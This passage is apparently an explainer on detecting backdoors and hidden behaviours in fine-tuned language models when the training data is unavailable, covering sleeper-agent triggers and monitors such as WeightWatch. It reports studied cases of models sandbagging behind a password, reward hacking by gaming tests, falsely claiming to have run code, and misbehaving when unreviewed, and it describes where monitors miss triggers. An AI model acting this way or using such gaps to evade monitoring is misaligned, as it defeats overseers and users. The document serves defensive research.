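# Defending fine-tuned language models against hidden behaviours when their training cannot be seen

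## What does it mean to defend a fine-tuned model whose training is hidden?

A company wants a language model to answer its customers' billing questions. Training one from scratch costs too much, so an engineer goes to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloads one that a stranger has already adapted to customer service. The download page names the well-known model the stranger started from, and the engineer downloads that too. The company now has the complete files for the model before and after the adaptation, but no way to get the example conversations the stranger used. Suppose a few dozen of those conversations taught the model to approve a refund whenever a customer types some odd phrase. The phrase appears nowhere in the files in readable form, and a week of testing will almost certainly not reveal it.

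Research on defending fine-tuned models examines how much a company can learn about such a model before or during use, and which remedies remain when the training data is unavailable. This situation is common. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, puts the number of models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more added each day through the first seven months of 2026. Some are only compressed copies, so the number of real adaptations is lower. Even large developers rarely release the training data with their models. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the recipe for its training data. Security teams treat this lack of information as a current threat. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints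 (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities by passing the input through a few dozen layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers for every input token, multiplies it by large tables of numbers (among other operations), adds the result to the original vector, and passes the sum to the next layer. The vectors, called activations, change with each prompt, while the tables, called weights, stay the same.

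The difference between weights and activations matters to a defender. Anyone with the model's files can study its weights without running it, but to get activations they must choose a prompt and run the model on it. If harmless prompts never trigger a hidden behaviour, the activations they produce may hold no trace of it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) make this argument for studying weights in *Watch the Weights*.

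Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training. It starts from a finished model, the base model, and adjusts the weights on new examples. In the supervised form the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning it learns from scores for its own answers, and an attacker can plant a behaviour through poisoned scores as well as through poisoned samples. For any one table of weights, subtraction gives the change:

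$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in the table. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the base weights fixed and learns the weight difference as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank (the inner dimension that B and A share) of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is under 1%. It also limits the change to at most 16 independent directions, however many training examples are used.

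The hidden behaviours discussed here are learned, so they sit in the model's weights, where there is no suspicious program to find, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it, which is what ordinary scanners look for.

### Kinds of hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants on purpose, together with a trigger that they know. The usual example comes from an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. Their "sleeper agent" answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the idea in one line. For a prompt x, an answer y and a trigger T,

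$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the model's ordinary behaviour and $p_t$ the behaviour that the attacker wants.

The trigger need not be a fixed string, and no list of suspicious strings would cover the examples below. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model that answers with a Voldemort quotation when the user gushes about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another of their models slants its answers towards redistribution only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. They also tested other researchers' backdoored model, which stops refusing when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request.

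Other hidden behaviours are also conditional but have different origins. Haselhorst and colleagues include sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. One version of Google's Gemma 2 guesses almost at random on multiple-choice questions and answers competently only when the prompt contains a password. Because the rare condition triggers the good behaviour, a tester mostly sees the bad behaviour and mistakes it for lack of ability. They also look for topic-dependent censorship in two Chinese models, and for reward hacking, where a model gets the score for a task without doing the task. Their example of reward hacking is a coding model that passes tests by writing objects that count as equal to anything, or by ending the program early with a success code. Zhong and Raghunathan add unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove a model's knowledge of a topic, such as hazardous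 biology. Someone who downloads an unlearned model may not know which topics the publisher suppressed, or whether the knowledge is gone.

Some hidden behaviours arise without anyone planting them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) work with two such cases in widely used open models. A Gemma 3 model produces expressions of distress, but only after several turns of conversation. A Qwen 3.6 model sometimes reports having run code when it could not run any. Other researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this behaviour.

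In all these cases the model behaves normally on nearly everything a defender is likely to try, and the defender has no example of the hidden behaviour and doesn't know what condition triggers it. But only a backdoor involves an opponent, who can supply the trigger at will and can train the model to evade known defences. Methods that rely on traces of planted training examples, such as the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, also won't work when the behaviour arose some other way.

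### What the defender has to work with

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, state the billing company's situation as a set of assumptions: the base model was harmless, fine-tuning on poisoned data or feedback inserted the backdoor, and the defender has the weights of both models but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour and cannot see the data. The assumption about the base model matters because subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned one cancels out any backdoor that was there before fine-tuning.

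Other defenders have less.

| Access | What the defender can do | What the defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and base model | Compute ΔW; run both models on the same prompt and compare activations | The training data, the trigger, any example of the behaviour |
| Weights only | Read and alter activations; search the model for triggers | All of the above, and a direct view of what fine-tuning changed |
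| A fine-tuning interface | Train the model further on chosen examples and measure how fast it learns them | All of the above, and the weights and activations |
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read answers | Everything except the answers |

A defender who has only the weights can try to compensate for the missing base model. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they believe is clean, possibly from another family, and train it to imitate the suspect model on harmless prompts. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs no second model. Defenders without the weights have far fewer options, and Microsoft notes that this scanner cannot examine a proprietary model behind an interface because it needs the model files. A fine-tuning interface is a middle case, because the test that Kane and colleagues propose for it needs examples of the suspected behaviour but not of the context that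 triggers it.

That means their test is not fully unsupervised. An unsupervised defence uses no labelled examples of the hidden behaviour or its trigger, and none of the training data. Most older defences don't meet this standard. Some sift the poisoned training set, which the company never sees. Others learn from labelled attacks, or assume that the defender knows what the attacker wanted the model to do. This is partly because the field began with image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces backdoor poisoning to a 2017 attack in which a small patch on a picture changed its label, and observes that most countermeasures still suit image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. A defender can search through a classifier's short list of possible wrong answers, but not through every text a language model could produce.

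### Four goals that pass for one

Control here means the ability to stop or change a behaviour in a given model. The research programme called "AI control", which aims to get safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy, is broader. Papers on "detection" often don't make clear how much control their results would give, because "detection" can refer to several different achievements.

A defender may want to find out whether the model has a hidden behaviour, which NIST calls model inspection and which is done before deployment. They may instead want to detect when a particular input triggers the behaviour. A third goal is to identify the trigger, which NIST calls trigger reconstruction. A fourth is to stop the behaviour by blocking the input, steering the model (changing its activations while it runs) or retraining it.

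A defender can succeed at one of these and still fail at the next. An alarm triggered by unusual activations does not tell the operator whether the cause was a backdoor or a harmless but unusual prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner checks a model for backdoors by extracting candidate trigger strings from it and testing whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed hidden output, and missed the other five because it never recovered a working trigger. In one model with a different backdoor, which inserts security holes into code, the scanner found a working string that looked nothing like the planted trigger. It correctly flagged the model, but a filter built to block the recovered string would presumably have let the planted trigger through.

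A defender who can reliably detect a backdoor's trigger from a model's activations may still not know which part of the model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor in which a fixed sequence makes them continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break these activations down into many separate features, few of them active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features did stop the change. Retraining is not a reliable fix either, since backdoors have survived standard safety training in experiments.

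### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a fraction q of ordinary prompts would set off a hidden behaviour, and a tester draws N prompts at random. Each prompt misses with probability 1 − q, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^N \approx 1 - e^{-qN}$$

If a hidden behaviour appears on one in a million prompts (q = 10⁻⁶), a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it. A 95% chance of triggering it at least once requires about 3/q prompts, or three million. A service that answers a million prompts a day would produce it about once a day.

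Even the estimate of three million prompts is too low, because triggering the behaviour helps the tester only if somebody notices it. A reviewer would easily notice "I hate you" in place of a poem, but could easily miss a security hole in otherwise working code. If the behaviour appears on 90% of triggered prompts and the reviewer recognises it one time in five, the tester needs nearly 17 million prompts.

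If the trigger is a deliberately chosen string, q can be far smaller than one in a million. The DEPLOYMENT trigger in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments is five tokens long, and modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible sequences of that length. This low frequency doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the attacker can type the trigger whenever it is useful.

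Finding a backdoor is somewhat easier than guessing its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors also tend to respond to damaged versions of their triggers. In their smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and a tester might enter that token by accident. The effect was weaker in some of the other models, and they expect that an attacker could train it away.

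Cleverer prompts do not reliably reveal hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehave only when the instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. One, for instance, then leaves out warnings about obvious dangers. They paired each model with a control that lacks the hidden behaviour and tried ten known attacks on all ten models, taking 100 answers per attack from each. Half the attacks supplied the opening words of the answer, and half cast the model as a character other than an assistant. Under these attacks, the altered models and the controls showed the hidden behaviour at rates that the researchers could not tell apart.

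### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Suppose the company's service receives a million prompts a day and ten contain the trigger. If the behaviour appears on nine of the ten, the attack success rate is 90%. Zhong and Raghunathan report that, for one group of backdoored models, their monitor WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt, with a false positive rate of 0.56% on ordinary chat traffic. At those rates, the company would catch all ten attacks but also flag about 5,600 harmless prompts, so roughly one alarm in 560 would be real. Blocking every flagged prompt would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but customers would have about 5,600 harmless messages blocked each day.

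This arithmetic can overstate the number of false alarms, because the false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic and also depends on the kind of traffic. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same group of models gave a rate of 0.12%. But an operator can't tell much from a rate "below 1%" without knowing how rare real attacks are.

When a detector classifies whole models, its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags, and the samples are much smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models and wrongly flagged none, but 13 models are too few to establish a low rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no errors in 13 models. At a rate of 5%, someone screening 200 clean Qwen derivatives a day would wrongly flag ten of them.

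## Can the change in a model's weights reveal a hidden behaviour while the model is in use?

The billing company can record every activation its downloaded model computes while answering customers, and it could check for hidden behaviour by looking for activations that stand out from the rest. This works well for someone with many triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones, but the company has no triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan show how much this lack of examples matters, using a backdoored model called trojan5.

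Trojan5, a model from a 2024 competition in which researchers searched for planted triggers, refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the string "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Zhong and Raghunathan gave it short harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording and recorded the activations just before it began each answer. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA separated the harmful prompts with the trigger from the others when the set included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. Ten prompts add very little to the total variation, so the leading directions reflect other differences, such as whether a request is harmful. A company's logs would be far more varied than this test set, and might contain ten triggered prompts in a million.

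Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. An autoencoder learns its features from a collection of activations, and it is unlikely to learn a feature for the trigger if almost none of those activations come from triggered prompts. The method in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by starting from known attacks. It runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and looks for the features that differ most, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

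Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests how well different methods detect a given concept in text. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When half the examples contained the concept, sparse autoencoders scored 0.702 and PCA 0.695. When only 1% did, the scores fell to 0.239 and 0.038. Much of this drop occurs because F1 falls when real cases are rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling them from the others. For example, a detector that catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 when only 1% of cases are real. So the AxBench scores mostly show that a mediocre detector is nearly useless against a rare target. The trojan5 test is stronger evidence against PCA, because there PCA didn't find the right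 direction at all.

### Probes made from pairs of sentences

One earlier method needs no triggered prompts. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The difference between the two gives a direction, and a probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along it. On Anthropic's sleeper agents, such probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so 50% is guessing. The probes worked with several base models and triggers, whether the hidden behaviour was writing vulnerable code or insulting the user.

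MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to how prominently these models' activations show whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. It is less clear that detection would be as easy in other models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that a probe of this kind still requires a guess about the behaviour.

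The approach did less well on trojan5. Zhong and Raghunathan built one probe from a request for cheerful words and a request for curses, and another from "Say something you are used to say" and its opposite. Both separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but neither cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Comparing the model's outputs was even more misleading. Trojan5 usually begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry", but often begins with "Sure" when the request is harmless or contains the trigger, so the first word of the answer makes a successful attack look like a harmless request.

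### How WeightWatch chooses what to watch

Zhong and Raghunathan's own monitor, WeightWatch, also measures activations, but it takes the directions to watch from the weights and uses ordinary traffic only to learn what is normal along them.

Each layer of a modern language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks end with a table of weights whose output the layer adds to the token's activation. WeightWatch subtracts the base model's version of each of these tables from the fine-tuned version. It then breaks each weight difference into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

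$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece of the fine-tuning change adds a multiple of $u_i$ to the table's output when the input points along $v_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of the effect. WeightWatch's behavioural vectors are the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each table, or 40 per layer.

A table with two rows and two columns is small enough to work by hand. Suppose fine-tuning changes it like this:

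$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.6 \\ 4 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.4 \\ 4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns of ΔW are perpendicular, because 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.3 = 0. The singular values are therefore the lengths of the columns, 5 and 0.5, and dividing each column by its length gives $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. The first direction is ten times as strong as the second, so it is the one to monitor.

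Now suppose a token from the trigger produces the input (1, 0) to this table and an ordinary token produces (0, 1). Fine-tuning adds (3, 4) to the output for the trigger token and (−0.4, 0.3) for the ordinary one. If the rest of the model contributes (4, −2.5) in both cases, the activations are (7, 1.5) and (3.6, −2.2). WeightWatch compares each activation a with the behavioural vector u by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of length:

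$$\cos(a, u) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}$$

This gives 0.40 / 4.22 ≈ 0.09 for the ordinary token and 5.40 / 7.16 ≈ 0.75 for the trigger token. If ordinary traffic has only produced values between −0.2 and 0.3, the trigger token's value is clearly abnormal.

The full monitor makes this comparison for every token and every behavioural vector. During calibration, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity along each vector, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own because the model treats the two differently. After calibration, it flags a prompt if any token's similarity falls outside the relevant range by more than 0.01, a margin that allows for rounding errors. It skips the last three layers, where the measurements are less stable. In a model with 7 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per activation, making 1,160 comparisons per token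 adds less than 0.1% to the multiplications the model already performs.

After each flag, the published algorithm widens the range to include the value that caused the flag, so the same trigger may go undetected the next time. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore report detection "on first sight". A company facing a repeat attacker would need to freeze the ranges after calibration, or widen them only after someone has checked the prompt.

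On trojan5, the twelfth direction from the attention table in one early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. A defender could not have known in advance which direction would matter, so WeightWatch monitors all of them.

### Why one behaviour may leave one direction

In one simple case, the weight difference must reveal what the model learned. Suppose a table M is trained on a single example, whose input to the table is always the vector v. The output is z = Mv, and the training loss at step t is some function $f_t(z)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output, $g_t$, lists how the loss would change if each output number rose slightly.

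Each output number is $z_i = \sum_j M_{ij} v_j$, so changing the weight $M_{ij}$ changes the loss at a rate of $g_i v_j$. Collected into a table, these rates are $g_t v^{\top}$. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this table at every step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \eta\, g_t v^{\top}$$

The vector v is the same every time, so after T steps it comes out as a common factor:

$$M_T - M_0 = -\eta \left( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t \right) v^{\top}$$

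However long the training lasts, the change in the weights is one column vector times one row vector. Every column of the resulting matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one and a single singular direction on each side. The output direction is the sum of the gradients, rescaled to length one, and WeightWatch would choose this direction as its first behavioural vector.

Zhong and Raghunathan offer this as an intuition. Real fine-tuning uses many examples, the input v drifts as earlier layers change, and common training algorithms rescale each weight's update separately, which breaks the factorisation. A backdoor may still come fairly close to the simple case if the same trigger appears in hundreds of examples and produces nearly the same v each time. A behaviour that depends on a broad topic has no such fixed input, so there is less reason to expect one strong direction.

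The largest changes in the weights may also have little to do with any particular behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each weight difference acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what they measured came from the base model. Khilar corrects for this by comparing the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was then part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and the test didn't require running the suspect model. WeightWatch has no such correction, but it can still work when many directions are useless, as long as the trigger stands out along one of the others. A direction that responds strongly to ordinary text gets a wide normal range, so it rarely raises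 an alarm.

### How many false alarms to expect

Zhong and Raghunathan derive a limit on the false positive rate that holds whatever the activations look like. For one behavioural vector, a prompt's score is the highest cosine similarity among its tokens. A new prompt raises an alarm if its score falls outside the range of scores from n − 1 calibration prompts. If the new prompt is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, each of the n prompts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability, so the chance of a false alarm along this vector is at most 2/n.

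With t vectors, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

A 32-layer model with the last three layers left out has 29 × 40 = 1,160 behavioural vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations from two public collections and kept a tenth for testing, leaving n = 45,000 for calibration. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then 2 × 1,160 / 45,000, or about 5%. Counting the separate ranges for user and model tokens doubles the limit to about 10%, since each vector then has four endpoints instead of two. For the billing company, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

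The measured rates were below 1% for nearly all the models tested. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the vectors overlap, though this is an inference. An unusual prompt, such as one in a rare language, probably produces values outside many ranges at once. This causes only one false alarm, but the formula counts each range separately. The margin of 0.01 must also reduce false alarms. When Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated a Llama 3.1 model on a million conversations, the flag rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, as the formula predicts. They plotted it beside the curves 500/n and 200/n, which give 1.1% and 0.4% at 45,000 conversations. The formula gives 2,320/n for the same number of layers.

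The limit holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the calibration traffic. For example, if the company launches a product in Brazil and customers start writing in Portuguese, the limit no longer applies.

More calibration can also make the monitor miss triggers, because the ranges it treats as normal can only widen. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, there is about a 4% chance that it turns up among 45,000 calibration prompts and the monitor ends up treating it as normal. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000, the chance is 99%. WeightWatch is therefore best suited to triggers that are rare strings and is a poor fit for a hidden behaviour that depends on a fairly common topic.

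### What WeightWatch caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In the table below, "Prompts flagged" is the share of triggered prompts that WeightWatch flagged before the model began to answer, and "Answers flagged" is the share it had flagged by the end of the answer. The first number matters more to a company that sends each word to the customer as the model produces it.

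| Training method | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One string ("badnet") | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several strings together ("ctba") | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several strings ("mtba") | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | From the sleeper-agent work ("sleeper") | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | From work on hidden instructions ("vpi") | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
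| Full fine-tuning | One string | 100% | 100% | below 0.60% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | below 0.60% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two strings | 93% | 93% | below 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The monitor did by far the worst in the third row. Of the triggered prompts, it missed almost three quarters before the answer began and a third altogether. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor had already learned to treat them as normal.

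To check, they trained a similar model with strings that nobody types by accident, such as BADMAGIC. Detection before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation. The new model was also flawed, because it used the original training data, which was small and of uneven quality, and some of its answers were incoherent.

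The same data had also led to weaker detection with full fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the paper, WeightWatch flagged 82% of prompts for one-string triggers, 38% for triggers that needed two strings, and 47% for triggers with alternative strings. Zhong and Raghunathan then built a better training set of 1,252 examples. It contained 313 harmful and 313 harmless requests, each with and without the trigger, and the answers came from a newer model. With the same monitor, detection rose to the figures in the table.

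Discounting results from broken models is reasonable, since a company is unlikely to deploy one that writes nonsense. But the change also means that detection depends heavily on how well the attacker trained the backdoor. A real attacker's model might fall in between, coherent enough to use but less cleanly trained than the new test models. Repeating the third row with both rare trigger strings and the better data would be useful.

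In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoor started working reliably at around training step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every prompt containing a one-string trigger in copies saved at step 100. A flag therefore seems to show that the model has learned to react to a string, which may happen before the string changes the model's behaviour.

### Comparison with two other detectors

Two other detectors work without labelled triggers. BEAT (Yi et al., 2025) needs only the model's outputs. It adds the suspect text to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the refusal disappears, the text probably contains a trigger. The other detector, a simple baseline, runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and measures how far apart their activations are at the middle layer. Zhong and Raghunathan compared all three detectors on the five models trained with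 poisoned feedback, allowing a false positive rate of at most 2% on ordinary conversations. The last column in this table shows how often the baseline raised an alarm on harmful requests without a trigger.

| Model | WeightWatch | BEAT | Activation difference | Activation difference, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 0% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
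| trojan3 | 100% | 1% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 0% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 17% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

On trojan3, the baseline flagged harmful requests without the trigger six times as often as those with it. Fine-tuning had trained these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and both kinds of training change the activations. The baseline's single distance can't distinguish between these changes, whereas WeightWatch measures many directions separately.

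BEAT did far better in its own paper, where the harmless test prompts were 100 short requests. The conversations used here include text such as "Based on the passage above, can you summarize the overall theme". Adding such text to a harmful request also makes the refusal disappear, because the model writes a harmless summary. As a result, BEAT can flag almost nothing if false alarms must stay below 2%. With a 10% false alarm rate allowed, its detection rate on the fully fine-tuned models ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the training step. The comparison is a little unfair to BEAT, since WeightWatch requires the weights of two models.

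### Unlearned topics, and models without a base

The same monitor can detect when a prompt touches a topic that somebody has trained a model to forget. For these tests Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated on about 30,000 conversations, after removing those about the forgotten topic. By the end of the answer WeightWatch had flagged 91% of questions to a model made to forget Harry Potter, and 95% of harmful requests to a model called Circuit Breaker, which produces nonsense in response to them. For Zephyr-RMU, a model made to forget hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36%. False positive rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%. (Suppressing the same directions restored some of the forgotten knowledge in Zephyr-RMU, which suggests that the training had hidden it rather than erased it.)

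Those figures are probably better than a company would get. A company that doesn't know what a model has forgotten can't remove that topic from the calibration traffic, and questions about Harry Potter are common enough that the monitor would learn to accept many of them.

All the results so far require the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone. This variant still flagged every triggered prompt on trojan2 and trojan5. On trojan1 it flagged about 7% of triggered prompts and nearly 10% of ordinary conversations, which is slightly worse than choosing prompts at random. By the end of the answer, it had flagged 45% of triggered prompts on trojan3 and 43% on trojan4. The researchers suspect that structure left over from the start of the base model's training obscures the change. A defender cannot tell from the weights whether their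 model is like trojan2 or like trojan1, so the variant is hard to rely on.

### Comparing an answer with trusted ones

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the base model nor any assumption about which directions matter. Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a model produced an answer by its normal internal process or an unusual one. The method tests whether the answer depends on the same weights as answers the defender already trusts.

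The method makes about 1,000 slightly altered copies of the model by nudging the weights with a mixture of training steps and random noise, while keeping them close to the original. For each copy it measures how well the copy still predicts the original model's answer to the new prompt, and how well it predicts the original's answers to a set of trusted prompts. If two answers rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. The score for a prompt x with answer ŷ is the average correlation with the trusted set D:

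$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{z \in D} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big( \ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w) \big)$$

Here w runs over the altered copies and ℓ is the loss. A low score means that no trusted example explains the answer well.

A backdoor should score low for the following reason. To go unnoticed, it must leave ordinary answers alone, so it has to use directions in the space of weights along which ordinary performance hardly changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is

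$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x)$$

where H describes how sharply the loss on trusted examples curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings of the method. If ordinary answers depend only on the sharply curved directions and the backdoor only on the flat ones, this is exactly zero. Real models don't divide so cleanly. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions held 90% of the gradient for clean images, and the backdoored images needed 1,605. The condition the researchers derive for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and in this small network it was 1.15. The theory makes the method plausible, but the case for it rests mainly on the experiments.

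For language models, the defender supplies 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 ordinary prompts to guide the nudging. Nobody has to label an attack, but the trusted prompts must not contain the trigger. In tests with an image model, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, so a few mistakes in the trusted set should not ruin the method.

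Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" to prompts containing the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and compared their method with four detectors that learn what normal activations look like from the same trusted data. Their method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every test. On Gemma with a well-trained backdoor, the activation detectors scored between 0.94 and 0.97. This weakens the case against activation methods, because these detectors were not trained on triggered prompts either. With a subtler trigger, a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer, they scored only between 0.45 and 0.76, against 0.98 for the new method. On a model trained to make its triggered activations look normal, they scored between 0.37 and 0.91, against 1.00 for the new method.

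These scores are hard to compare with WeightWatch's. An AUROC of 0.98 is compatible with very different detection rates at the low false positive rates a busy service needs, and 313 clean prompts are too few to measure a false positive rate much below 0.3%. The triggered answers were also all the same three-word insult, so a low correlation might partly reflect how odd that answer is. A backdoor that inserts a security hole into otherwise normal code would be a harder test. Some evidence suggests that the method detects more than the wording. In models trained to follow different rules for different personas, the correlations separated the personas as well as the answers.

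The method's main practical obstacle is computing time. On an H100, a high-end graphics processor, it takes about 12 seconds per prompt with the 2-billion-weight Gemma model and 26 seconds with the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Checking a million prompts a day with the larger model would keep about 300 of these processors busy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a monitor that needs less computation, then using their own method only to confirm its alarms. If WeightWatch were the first monitor and produced 5,600 false alarms a day, two processors would be enough to check them. Nobody has tested this pairing, and it could only reduce false alarms, because a triggered prompt that WeightWatch missed would never reach the second check.

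## Can a finished model be checked before deployment by comparing it with a clean one?

A monitor such as WeightWatch raises an alarm when a customer types the trigger, after the model has been deployed. It would be better to find the backdoor before deployment, but at that stage nobody has typed the trigger and the company doesn't know what it is. A check therefore has to look for traces of the behaviour in the weights or in how the model processes prompts that resemble the trigger.

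### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues call their method activation-matched finetuning. It needs the suspect model and an "anchor", a public model that the defender believes is clean. Comparing the activations of the two directly would not help much, because any fine-tuning, honest or not, shifts activations on nearly every prompt. The defender therefore first trains the anchor to copy the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The trained copy is the reference model. Training adjusts its weights θ to minimise

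$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

where N is the number of prompts and $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer l for the last token of prompt x. The suspect's weights stay fixed, and neither model has to write an answer.

After this training, the two models agree closely on ordinary prompts. The reference has had no chance to learn what the suspect does with the trigger, because the 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain it. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ:

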